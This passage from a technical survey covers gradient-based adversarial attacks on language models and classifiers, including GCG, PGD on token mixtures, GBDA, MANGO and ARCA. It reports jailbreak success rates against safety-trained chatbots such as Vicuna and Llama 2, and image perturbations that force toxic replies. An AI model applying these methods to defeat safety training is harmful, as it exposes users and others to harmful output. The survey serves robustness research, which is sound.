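Ranking tokens by direction alone can also fail, because it ignores distance. A fifth token at (0, 2) would lie exactly downhill from token a, with a cosine of 1. But its loss would be 1.25, the same as a's, because the move overshoots the bottom of the bowl and climbs the other side. A token very close to a could also have a cosine of 1 but lower the loss by almost nothing.

The distinction between direction and length doesn't affect the ranking if the attacker compares one-hot vectors, because every replacement then has the same straight-line length, √2. HotFlip divides by length to make insertions and deletions comparable with single flips, since inserting or deleting a letter shifts the rest of the word and so counts as several flips.

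Another remedy is to leave out distant tokens. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) argues that GCG and AutoPrompt need large batches of measurements only because they apply the estimate to tokens too far from the current one. GlitchMiner searches for glitch tokens, which a model handles so badly that it often cannot repeat them on request. These tokens typically result from flaws in training, such as their near absence from the training data.

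The program prompts the model to repeat a token and computes the entropy of its next-token probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the model is. It then uses the gradient to estimate the entropy for the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings, measures the actual entropy for the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it checked were glitch tokens. Magikarp, an alternative method that searches for unusual embeddings, found 554.

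Detection fell significantly when Wu and colleagues removed the restriction to neighbours, and it generally fell as they enlarged the neighbourhood. The program also worked well when it measured only one token per step. Wu and colleagues conclude that the estimate is accurate enough for neighbours that large batches are unnecessary.

But the same results have another possible explanation. Glitch tokens often cluster in embedding space, as Wu and colleagues mention, and an earlier detection method exploits this. The neighbours of one glitch token are therefore likely to include others, whether or not the estimate is accurate. Enlarging the neighbourhood would lower the score simply by bringing in more ordinary tokens. Separating the two explanations would require comparing estimated with measured entropy at different distances, or choosing neighbours at random.

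A neighbourhood can also be too small. In the four-token example, an attacker who considered only a's nearest neighbour, d, would find nothing useful. With two neighbours, b ranks first, and with all three, c does. How far the attacker should look depends on the curvature of the loss and the density of tokens around the current one, and both vary from place to place.

### Testing the ranking on Gemma

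Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, tested the ranking in detail on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to interpret the model rather than attack it. They studied directions in its internal activations that a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, had identified as likely features. One such feature responds to text about magnets, another to words such as "bit" and "little". They searched for a prompt that activates a given feature as strongly as possible. The search is the same as in an attack, except that the negative activation replaces the loss.

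To check the ranking, they replayed the stored GCG runs with the best and worst final results for each of 50 features. Along these runs, they drew 64 new replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient ranks, and 64 more from tokens to which Gemma assigned high probability. They recorded which replacements increased the activation, and by how much.

Among the 1,024 tokens the gradient ranked best, a replacement near the bottom of the list was about as likely to help as one near the top. The few very large improvements came more often from the top, however, and the best ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement.

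Gemma's vocabulary contains about 256,000 tokens, so the 1,024 best-ranked ones are the top 0.4%. This group could still be better than the rest of the vocabulary even though the improvements are spread evenly within it. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, the better ranks contained more of the improvements.

The gradient's ranking had a systematic error among the tokens that Gemma considered likely. The best ranks again held more than their share of the improvements and the middle ranks were nearly even, but there was a second cluster of improvements at the very bottom. Most of the tokens there were punctuation and formatting marks. GCG measures the loss only for tokens that the gradient has shortlisted, so it would never have tested these tokens and cannot correct this kind of error.

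### A search without gradients

Cardoso and colleagues also compared GCG with a beam search that uses no gradients and builds a prompt from left to right. The beam search extends each of 128 partial prompts with 32 tokens that Gemma considers likely, measures the activation of every extended prompt, and keeps the best 128. GCG starts with six complete prompts of ten tokens and revises them over 50 steps, measuring 32 replacements at a time, drawn from the 512 best-ranked tokens.

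The comparison covered 486 features, 81 from each of six layers. GCG found the stronger prompt for 56.4% of them and the beam search for 43.6%. GCG did better in the early layers, and the beam search did slightly better in the last ones. Each method succeeded on many features where the other failed.

GCG led by only 56 to 44, but it also scored far fewer candidates than the beam search. Based on the settings, the beam search scored up to about 41,000 texts per feature (128 × 32 × 10), most of them shorter than ten tokens. GCG scored at most 9,600 (6 × 32 × 50) and computed 300 gradients.

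The two methods differ in more than the gradient. The beam search can only add tokens at the end and cannot revise earlier ones. Cardoso and colleagues, who measured a feature's activation at the last token, point out that such a search might repeat the one word that triggers the feature when a better beginning would raise the activation more. But the beam search is also restricted to likely tokens, which may steer it towards sensible text in a way that GCG's random draws from its shortlist do not. The comparison therefore cannot show how much the gradient contributed to either outcome.

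GCG's results also depended heavily on luck. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it three times from the same starting prompt, the gap between the best and worst run was typically 20% of the strongest activation in their reference texts. In 62% of cases, starting from a fluent prompt gave a better result than starting from random tokens. So a poor final prompt may come from an unlucky early choice that the search couldn't recover from, even if the ranking at each step was reasonable.

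ADAPT, the paper's own method, starts with a beam search, then mixes replacements from the gradient ranking with tokens the model considers likely. It beat GCG on 70.4% of the features and the beam search on 84.0%. The mixture may help because likely tokens include some of the punctuation that the gradient undervalues. But ADAPT also maintains several separate groups of prompts, so the gain can't be attributed to the mixture alone.

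### Replacing the gradient with a guess

If the ranking is this noisy, a rough approximation of the gradient might work just as well. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal activations during the forward pass, so they didn't need a backward pass. They used the predictions to choose GCG's shortlists and left the rest of the attack unchanged, including how it measures the true loss. The table gives the percentage of requests from two standard test sets on which each method got past the model's safety training.

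| Model and test set | Random tokens, no search | GCG, exact gradient | GCG, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 5.9% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 8.1% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

The predicted gradient did at least as well as the exact one in all four rows, though the differences are within the margin of error. On a newer model, Qwen3 4B, neither version succeeded on more than 5% of the requests.

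Another experiment in the same paper suggests why the prediction is good enough. When Ciosek and colleagues applied FGSM directly to the embeddings of Qwen2.5 3B, replacing the exact gradient with a predicted one reduced the success rate on HarmBench from 24.5% to 11.6%. FGSM acts on the gradient without checking the result, so errors in the prediction directly affect the attack. GCG tests the shortlisted replacements before choosing one, so a poor shortlist does little harm as long as some entries are good.

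In a test on Qwen2.5 3B, the predicted gradients for attacks on embeddings matched the true gradients only loosely, with cosines between 0.33 and 0.43. Ciosek and colleagues do not give a cosine for the predictor they used with GCG. They trained it on true gradients from earlier GCG runs with the same target opening, so it may have learned which tokens generally make that opening more likely. That would help shortlist tokens even if the predictor missed the details of each prompt. The result shows that GCG does not need an exact gradient, but not that it could work without gradients.

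### Is the ranking worth its cost?

The gradient is probably a noisy guide to good replacements rather than a useless one. If it carried no information, good tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary would not concentrate at the better ranks, and the top of the shortlist would not produce more than its share of the large gains. The main evidence that it is useless is the even spread of improvements in Gemma and the success of predicted gradients. Geisler and colleagues also found that a better objective beat the original attack even with random suggestions, which suggests that the choice among measured replacements matters more than the gradient.

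The gradient is a noisy guide, but computing it adds little to an attack's operation count. If an attacker measures 32 replacements for each backward pass, the backward pass adds only about 6%. Zou and colleagues likewise say that forward passes are by far the largest part of GCG's computation.

In practice, computing the gradient can take up a large share of the running time. Ciosek and colleagues generated attacks 1.5 to 3 times as fast with predicted gradients, which implies that the exact gradient had taken between a third and two thirds of the time. This may be because graphics cards process large batches of forward passes very efficiently. On those timings, an attacker who chose replacements at random could take 1.5 to 3 times as many steps in the same time, so ranking by gradient would have to make each step more productive by the same factor to be worthwhile.

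Running GCG with random shortlists for the same length of time would test this directly. The random-token method in Ciosek and colleagues' table makes a single draw and never measures the loss, so, as they point out, it is not such a test. Cardoso and colleagues tested random replacements only at points along stored GCG runs, so they could not see where a whole search without the ranking would have ended.

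## Making the input continuous and turning it back into text

GCG searches only over real tokens. A relaxation instead lets the attacker take gradient steps through the space between tokens and choose real tokens later. The four relaxations in the table differ in what the gradient steps change and in how they turn the result back into text.

| Relaxation | What the gradient changes | How the result becomes tokens |
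|---|---|---|
| Perturbed embeddings, for training only | The embeddings of a training text | It never does |
| Perturbed embeddings, decoded | The embeddings of the text under attack | A language model decodes them |
| Distribution over tokens | The probability of each token at each position | The attacker samples from the distribution |
| Mixture of tokens | The weight of each token at each position | The attacker takes the token with the largest weight |

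### The discretisation gap

In the four-token vocabulary, with a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (−1, 1.5) and d = (1.5, −1), the attacker wants to lower the loss (u − 0.5)² + (v − 1)². If the attacker could choose any embedding, they would pick (0.5, 1), where the loss is 0. No mixture of tokens reaches that point, because a mixture is a weighted average of the four embeddings. The best mixture is 25% a and 75% b, which has the embedding (0.25, 0.75) and a loss of 0.125.

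The best single token, b, has a loss of 0.25. An attacker who rounds the best mixture to the token with the largest weight gets b, whose loss is 0.125 worse than the mixture's. This difference is the discretisation gap.

The model can process the averaged embedding, but no text has that embedding. Choosing a 25% of the time and b 75% of the time gives an average loss of 0.25·1.25 + 0.75·0.25 = 0.5, four times the loss of the mixture. Wherever the loss curves upwards, as it does here, a mixture has a lower loss than the average loss of its tokens, so the relaxed loss makes an attack look more effective than it is.

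### Training on embeddings that match no text

During training, perturbed embeddings do not have to be turned back into text, so every small gradient step produces a valid input, and the change does not have to be imperceptible to a reader.

Miyato and colleagues took one such step for each training text:

r = −ε·g/‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the log probability of the correct label with respect to all of the text's embeddings, and ‖g‖ is its straight-line length. They limited the length of the whole change instead of its largest coordinate, so the best first-order step keeps the gradient's proportions, not just its signs. They trained the classifier on both the original and the perturbed embeddings. They also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance, because otherwise the model could have made them so large that a change of length ε no longer mattered.

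On film reviews, the error rate fell from 7.39% to 5.91% with a variant that uses the step that changes the classifier's prediction most. Finding this step requires no labels, so the classifier can also learn from unlabelled reviews. Random noise helped less than any of the gradient-based versions, as it had with images. In the classifiers trained normally or with noise, "bad" was still among the ten nearest neighbours of "good".

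In *TAVAT*, Li and Qiu (2021) allowed larger changes to tokens with larger gradients. They also started each token's change from the change that token had received in earlier texts, whereas previous methods started from random noise. BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, rose from 78.3 to 80.9. Part of such gains comes from perturbing embeddings at all. On the GLUE test of whether one sentence follows from another, ordinary training reached 63.5%, an earlier method that limits only the total change to the text reached 70.0%, and TAVAT reached 74.0%.

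Higher accuracy on ordinary text does not show that a classifier can resist attacks. Miyato and colleagues proposed their method only to make the classifier generalise better, since a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embeddings. A rough calculation from their settings suggests that the training perturbations were also small compared with the distance between words. Each rescaled embedding for the film reviews had 256 coordinates with a variance of 1, so two words drawn at random from the reviews were typically about √(2·256) ≈ 23 apart. An ε of 5, which worked well, limited the total perturbation to a whole review, and reviews averaged 239 words. Replacing one word with an unrelated one therefore moves the text more than four times as far as any perturbation in training, though related words will be closer together.

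The evidence on discrete attacks fits this. Retraining with this method gave Ebrahimi and colleagues' character-level classifier only limited protection against HotFlip. In *TextGrad*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) also judge that training on embedding perturbations does not defend effectively against strong token-replacement attacks.

### Decoding the perturbed embeddings

PGD got stuck in the four-token example because it returned to the token a after every short step. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* by decoding the embeddings after each step but continuing from the undecoded embeddings. Short steps can then add up until the decoded text changes. They call the attack T-PGD, for textual projected gradient descent.

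The decoder comes from BERT, a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanked-out words from the surrounding text. Its last component, the head, turns internal vectors into tokens. For each text, the program blanks out one random word, adds noise to the embeddings and passes them through 7, 10 or 11 of BERT's layers, depending on the dataset. The head then turns the resulting vectors into a complete text. Because the layers have already combined information from all positions, the head can produce words that fit their context, which a search for the nearest embedding cannot do.

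If the text is new and closer in meaning to the original than earlier candidates, the program submits it to the classifier under attack. If the classifier still classifies it correctly, the program takes another gradient step. A second term in the loss discourages perturbations that would prevent the head from reconstructing the original text.

The gradients came from the attacker's own BERT classifier, and the classifiers under attack returned only labels. On short sentences from film reviews, T-PGD fooled four classifiers in 93.6% to 97.3% of cases. Replacing the gradient steps with random noise of the same mean and variance still fooled them in 47% to 57% of cases, so about half of the success did not depend on the gradient's direction. Removing the reconstruction term raised the success rate to over 99% but made the texts less fluent and less similar to the originals.

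Yuan and colleagues also asked three people to label a sample of the sentences. Their labels matched the correct ones for 92% of the original sentences, 68% of those altered by T-PGD, and 48% of those altered by BERT-Attack, a rival method that uses no gradients. Many of T-PGD's successful attacks therefore probably changed what the sentence meant to a human reader.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) describes an algorithm called PEZ, which also keeps an unrounded copy of the embeddings but computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens. Suppose it starts from a in the four-token example and subtracts 0.1 times the gradient at each step. The copy moves to (0.9, 0.2), (0.8, 0.4), (0.7, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). All four steps use the gradient at a, but the steps add up, and after the fourth the copy is closer to b than to a.

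### Optimising a distribution over tokens

The gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) of Guo and colleagues optimises a probability distribution over texts rather than a single altered text. It adjusts a table Θ with one row per position and one column per token, and the softmax turns each row into token probabilities. The attack minimises the average loss over texts sampled from these probabilities.

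This average has no discretisation gap as a goal, because every text in it is real. In the four-token example, the lowest average is 0.25, which the attacker gets by always choosing b. But the program has to draw soft tokens with the Gumbel-softmax to get a gradient, and the gap returns to the extent that those tokens are still mixtures.

Working with probabilities also lets the attacker add other differentiable terms to the loss. Guo and colleagues penalised texts with low probability under a language model and texts whose meaning differed from the original's according to another automatic measure. After the optimisation, they sampled up to 100 texts and stopped at the first that the classifier got wrong. The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers, a version of GPT-2 and a version of BERT, before and after the attack.

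| Texts | GPT-2, no attack | GPT-2, attacked | BERT, no attack | BERT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) | 99.2% | 5.2% | 99.2% | 7.1% |
| News items (AG News) | 94.8% | 6.6% | 95.1% | 2.5% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.8% | 2.9% | 97.3% | 4.7% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.8% | 7.6% | 93.0% | 3.0% |

The paper's running text gives BERT's unattacked accuracy on news as 94.2% instead of 95.1%. BERT-Attack, which Guo and colleagues considered arguably the best earlier attack on BERT, had reduced that accuracy to 10.6%. The distribution also helps attacks transfer to other models, because the attacker can keep sampling from it. Texts drawn from a distribution optimised on GPT-2 reduced the BERT classifier's accuracy on news to 8.8%, with an average of 107 queries.

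In these figures, any changed answer counts as an error, even when the altered text should have a different label. One test item pairs a sentence about observing official limits on pesticides with the claim that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration. The attack changed "no" to "varying", and the classifier's answer went from contradiction to entailment, which is arguably right for the altered text.

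The table Θ is also large. It needs about 10 million numbers for a 200-token text with GPT-2's vocabulary, although replacing a few tokens is usually enough to fool the classifier. Since each row belongs to a fixed position, the attack can replace tokens but not insert or delete them.

Before GBDA, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) used a similar method in *Knowing When to Stop* to try to make translation models produce very long outputs. They optimised a distribution over the input tokens with PGD and the Gumbel-softmax, then sampled real tokens from it. Output length is not differentiable, so they instead lowered the model's score for the end token at each position. Some translations were 50 times as long as the input.

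Hou and colleagues relax both the choice of which positions to change and the choice of which replacement from a shortlist to put there. Their attack samples definite choices before it computes the loss, so the loss is always computed on a real text. On short film-review sentences, the attack fooled a BERT classifier 93.5% of the time and took 3.65 seconds per text, compared with 85.7% and 11.44 seconds for GBDA. Yuan and colleagues had measured only 57% for GBDA on the same dataset, probably because they did not give it the gradients of the classifier under attack.

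### Projected gradient descent on mixtures

A softmax never gives any token a weight of exactly zero, so GBDA's distributions can remain spread over much of the vocabulary. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) instead optimises the mixture weights directly. The weights at each position form a list of numbers that must be at least zero and add up to 1. The set of all such lists is called the probability simplex. With three tokens, it is a triangle with a real token at each corner and mixtures everywhere else.

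One round of the attack has four steps:

1. Subtract a multiple of the gradient from the weights.
2. Project back onto the simplex by subtracting the same number from every weight and setting negative results to zero. The program chooses the number so that the weights add up to 1.
3. If the weights are too evenly spread, push them away from an even mixture and towards the corners.
4. Take the token with the largest weight at each position, measure the loss of that real text, and keep the text if it is the best so far.

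In the four-token example, the weights start at (1, 0, 0, 0) and their gradient is (1, −2, −4, 3.5). Subtracting 0.1 times the gradient gives (0.9, 0.2, 0.4, −0.35). The projection subtracts about 0.167 from each weight and sets the last one, for token d, to zero, which leaves roughly (0.73, 0.03, 0.23, 0). The loss of the mixture has fallen from 1.25 to 0.38, but token a still has the largest weight, so the real text has not changed yet. Repeating the first two steps eventually leads to the best mixture, 25% a and 75% b, which rounds to b.

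The third step is meant to limit the discretisation gap by accepting a worse mixture in return for one closer to real text. It uses the Gini index, a measure of entropy equal to 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. The index is 0 for a real token and 0.375 for the best mixture. A mixture of 11% a and 89% b has an index of about 0.2 and a loss of about 0.16, so rounding it to b would raise the loss by only about 0.09, compared with 0.125 for the best mixture.

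Geisler and colleagues tested the attack on safety-trained chatbots, with a fixed opening as the target. The table gives the results for Vicuna 7B.

| Attack | Success rate after 60 seconds per prompt | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on mixtures | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

With batches of 256 replacements per step, GCG tested about 77 real prompts per second, while PGD tested about 28 and still succeeded slightly more often. Each PGD gradient step must therefore have helped more than each GCG measurement, at least on this model. The PGD times come from running 25 prompts in parallel and dividing by 25. The success rate also depends on a lenient test, which only searches the reply for patterns that indicate a refusal. In the 2025 experiments with a fixed target, PGD did not consistently beat token replacement.

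The entropy limit made only a small difference. The average loss on Vicuna was 0.092 without the entropy limit or variable prompt length, 0.085 when the program could vary the prompt's length smoothly, and 0.078 with both features. The standard errors are around 0.01, so these differences could be due to chance. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the advantage over GBDA to optimising the weights directly. In an example on Falcon, another model, the attack narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10, but it still sometimes went many steps without finding a better real prompt. The researchers conclude that real prompts are much harder to find than relaxed ones.

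### Rounding one position at a time

Rounding errors can add up across many positions. Suppose there are only two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1, and the loss of a ten-token text is the squared difference between the sum of its embeddings and 6. If every position starts with the same mixture, gradient descent gives each one the value 0.6, and the loss is 0. Rounding all ten positions at once turns every 0.6 into 1, so the sum becomes 10 and the loss becomes 16.

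An attacker can round only the first position to 1 and then optimise the other nine again. Those nine now need to add up to 5, so each falls to about 0.56. If the attacker repeats these two steps, the remaining positions can always reach the sum they need, and the final text has six 1s, four 0s and a loss of 0.

*Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (Gaiński and Bałazy, 2023) uses this idea in an attack called MANGO. After each round of optimisation, the program picks the position whose weights are spread most evenly across tokens. Rounding that position is likely to raise the loss the most, so it should happen while many other positions can still be adjusted to compensate. The program scores tokens for the position by their current weight and by how closely moving towards them follows the direction that reduces the loss. It then measures the loss for the few highest-scoring tokens, fixes the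 position to the one with the lowest loss, and optimises the remaining positions again.

Gaiński and Bałazy compared MANGO with a version that rounds every position at once but is otherwise meant to be the same. The table shows a BERT classifier's accuracy on 1,000 of its training texts per task. The last column shows its accuracy under the most effective of three gradient-free attacks. In the MNLI task, the classifier judges how two sentences relate.

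| Texts | No attack | All at once | GBDA | One by one (MANGO) | Best gradient-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 99.6% | 43.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 12.6% |
| IMDB | 98.2% | 30.5% | 6.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Yelp | 99.9% | 35.1% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 1.9% |
| MNLI, first sentence altered | 94.7% | 31.6% | 5.9% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| MNLI, second sentence altered | 94.7% | 8.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

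Rounding tokens one by one always beat rounding them all at once, often by more than 25 percentage points. MANGO ran the classifier 496 times per news item, compared with 102 for the all-at-once version, but GBDA ran it 1,098 times and did worse on every task except Yelp. In the loss curves for nine film reviews, the all-at-once version reached the lowest loss of the three while its tokens were still mixtures, then jumped far above the others when it rounded them. GBDA's loss was higher before rounding but rose much less during it.

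On the two sets of reviews, however, the best gradient-free attack did at least as well as MANGO. All three gradient-free attacks also kept the reviews closer to the originals than MANGO did, by an automatic similarity measure. Long texts offer many words to replace, so substituting likely words and checking the result may be enough.

### Writing the tokens out as text

Even when an attacker has found real tokens that work, the model can receive different ones. A chatbot or text classifier usually accepts text, not token numbers, and its tokeniser may split that text differently. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an attack chose the tokens "jui" and "cy". Written out, they make "juicy", which the tokeniser split into "juic" and "y", so the model received two tokens that the attacker had never tested.

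Guo and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens changed in this way, with little effect on the success of the attack. They computed all their accuracies after splitting the text again, so the results in the table already include this loss. If each token independently had a 2% chance of changing, a text of 20 tokens would have a 33% chance of at least one change, and a text of 200 tokens would have a 98% chance. The rate could be higher for a string made entirely of optimised tokens, because most tokens in an altered news item are still the ones the tokeniser produced. An attacker can avoid the problem by writing out each candidate, splitting it again and discarding it if the tokens differ.

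### Soft tokens against real ones

Akar's bachelor's thesis compares unrestricted embeddings with real tokens on a harmless task, getting a model to answer English questions in German. Akar first built a steering vector for answering in German, which is a list of numbers that pushes the model towards that behaviour when added to its internal activations. He then looked for a 20-token suffix that would produce the same activations from the input alone, using the squared distance between the two sets of activations as the loss. He used GCG's search for real tokens and gradient descent for soft tokens, which could be any embeddings.

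| Model | Steering strength | Soft tokens | Real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 96.67% | 53.33% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 93.33% | 80.00% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 93.33% | 86.67% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 70.00% | 96.67% |

At the lower strength, soft tokens did better on both models. At the higher strength, real tokens did better on Qwen, where the soft suffixes often produced empty replies. Akar suspects that the stronger vector pushed the activations to values so extreme that the model could no longer produce text. Real tokens may have done better because they could not match such a target as closely. As with fixed openings, a lower loss does not guarantee a stronger attack.

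The size of the advantage is uncertain because each percentage is based on 30 questions and most experiments used a single random seed. Gemma's score with real tokens rose from 53.33% to 70.00% when Akar stored the model's weights at higher precision, a difference he considers within normal variation between runs.

Akar rounded each optimised soft token to the real token whose embedding pointed in the most similar direction. The resulting suffixes produced no German replies, even though GCG's search had found suffixes of real tokens that worked for most questions.

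## What a failed text attack says about robustness

Had Akar tried only rounding, he might have wrongly concluded that no suffix of real tokens could make his two models answer in German. The same mistake is easy to make about behaviour that a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse. The tempting argument has two premises:

1. An attacker with full access to the model's weights searched for an adversarial input and found nothing.
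2. If there were an adversarial input, the search would have found it.

Concluding from a failed attack that no adversarial input exists assumes that the attack would have found one if it did. For small image classifiers, this assumption has some support, because Mądry and colleagues found that projected gradient descent (PGD) reached similar losses from 100,000 starting points. For text, researchers tested the assumption in June 2023 and found it badly wrong for the attacks of the time.

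### A chatbot that seemed to resist

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, first tried to make language models write short toxic phrases. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message, but could not change the marker that follows the message and tells the model to start its reply. They used GBDA, which optimises a distribution over tokens, and ARCA, which replaces tokens one at a time. An attack succeeded if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply.

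| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after it | GBDA, tokens before the question | GBDA, tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no chat or safety training) | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA (chat training only) | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna (chat and safety training) | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna resisted both attacks. When the added tokens came before the question, its safety training probably wasn't the reason, because ARCA did no better against LLaMA, which had no such training. The attacks may instead be weak.

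### How ARCA searches

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, designed ARCA to find a prompt x and an output o together, such as a harmless prompt that GPT-2 completes with an insult. The program maximises

φ(x, o) + λ·log p(o | x),

where φ measures how well the pair shows the behaviour, and the second term rewards outputs that the model is likely to write. The number λ sets the balance between them. ARCA cycles through the positions of the prompt and the output. At each one it ranks the vocabulary by an estimate, measures the true score of the best-ranked tokens, and keeps the best.

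AutoPrompt works in much the same way, but ARCA makes two changes to the estimate. First, when the position is in the output, ARCA computes the token's own probability exactly, for the whole vocabulary, with one forward pass. The gradient omits this probability and captures only the token's effect on later tokens, so the gradient of log p is zero for the last output token. Second, ARCA averages first-order estimates made at several random tokens, while AutoPrompt uses only the current token.

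In the four-token vocabulary, the ordinary estimate starting from a puts c ahead of b by 2, although b has by far the lower loss. Averaging the gradients at all four tokens gives (−0.25, −1.25) and reduces c's lead to 0.375. The ranking is still wrong, but measuring the loss of the two top-ranked tokens again finds b.

When the target is fixed, only the averaging matters. Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that make GPT-2 write given three-token toxic phrases. ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. These rates count only phrases for which at least one run of any method found a prompt. This restriction is sensible because some phrases may have no prompt that makes GPT-2 write them, and failing on those doesn't show a weakness in the search method. But it also excludes any phrase that has a working prompt all three methods missed. To measure those misses, researchers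 need tasks whose solutions they know from another source.

### Tasks with a known solution

The idea comes from work on images. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) modifies image classifiers so that every test image has an adversarial example, then runs the attacks that designers had used to claim their defences were robust. One of these attacks found the example only 4% of the time, so its failure against the original defence was weak evidence of robustness.

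Carlini and colleagues built the equivalent for GPT-2 in four steps:

1. Take a short passage from Wikipedia.
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it, either all sequences of a given length or a random million of them, and record what GPT-2 writes next each time.
3. Keep passages after which GPT-2 almost always writes the same thing, but not quite always.
4. Make the rarest continuation the target, and ask the attack to find a sequence that produces it.

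After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 nearly always writes "Obama". If a square bracket opens just before the name, GPT-2 may write a closing bracket instead. The researchers fixed the target's frequency at one in a million and let the attacker choose 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. They had already seen a sequence that works, so any failure is due to the attack. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each method solved, first with the original number of tokens and then with more.

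| Tokens the attacker may choose | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA missed almost nine in ten solutions, and still missed over two thirds with ten times as many tokens. The second premise of the tempting argument is therefore false for both attacks, at least on GPT-2.

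Brute force solves every task because the researchers kept only targets that it had already produced. An attacker starting afresh would need to try about 693,000 random sequences for an even chance of solving one task. The brute-force results therefore show that solutions exist, not that brute force is a practical attack. The tests also used only harmless tokens as targets. The researchers did not repeat them on Vicuna because the brute-force search would have taken too much computation. They argue that attacks too weak for GPT-2 are unlikely to work on harder models. That seems right, but it does not establish whether Vicuna has adversarial inputs.

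Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. In the 2022 image paper, some attacks passed the test even though another attack was later more effective against the same defence.

### The same goal through an image

In the second half of their paper, Carlini and colleagues attacked vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. An image encoder turns the image into vectors, and another component maps these into the token embedding space. The language model then processes them as soft tokens alongside the text embeddings. Every operation from the pixels to the logits is differentiable.

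The attack used ordinary PGD, starting from an image of random noise and adjusting the pixels for at most 500 steps. It computed the loss with teacher forcing on a fixed toxic target phrase. It succeeded every time on all four models. The table gives the average size of the change, measured as the ℓ2 norm over all pixel values.

| Model | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
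| Mini GPT-4 (RLHF version) | 100% | 2.71 |
| Mini GPT-4 (Instruct version) | 100% | 2.51 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

If the image was a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, stored as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, these lengths would mean a typical change of about half a brightness level to two and a half levels out of 255. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the average change needed to attack it was only three to four and a half times smaller.

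Image inputs meet the assumptions of gradient-based attacks that tokens violate. Apart from rounding, small changes to pixels are valid, and PGD can take steps short enough for the first-order estimate to hold. Because the target is fixed, the loss is differentiable and the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through sampled text. The picture starts as noise, so it doesn't matter whether people notice the change.

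Something besides discrete tokens may have protected Vicuna, the model on which Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA are based, because the two halves of the paper differ in other ways as well. One difference is the training that connected the language model to images. LLaVA's developers trained Vicuna further during this stage, which may have weakened its refusals, and LLaVA was also the easiest model to attack. Mini GPT-4's developers left Vicuna's weights unchanged and the attack still worked, so weakened refusals cannot explain everything. But even in Mini GPT-4, Vicuna's safety training had presumably used only text, and the soft tokens from a noise image may be unlike anything in that training.

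The other difference is how much the attacker can choose. Thirty tokens from a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's carry about 470 bits of information, whereas an 8-bit image of 224 by 224 pixels carries about 1.2 million. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) measures how much control an attacker needs when they can directly set a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Across models of very different sizes, controlling one bit of output took about 16 to 25 bits of input. At that rate, dictating 100 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary would take roughly 25,000 to 39,000 bits. The activations at one token position can supply that much because they consist of many real numbers, and the paper reports control of up to about 100 output tokens from a single position. Choosing one actual token supplies fewer than 16 bits. Some of the image attack's advantage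 could therefore come from its greater capacity. Attacking the embeddings of the same 30 tokens, with Vicuna's weights unchanged, would better separate the effect of discreteness from the effects of capacity and image training.

### The conjecture of June 2023

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might make safety-trained models produce harmful output, because language models are vulnerable to soft tokens and existing text attacks miss solutions that exist. Neither reason proves the conjecture. The soft tokens that work may be far from any real token, as the discretisation gap showed, and we cannot infer from a weak attack's failure what a strong attack would find.

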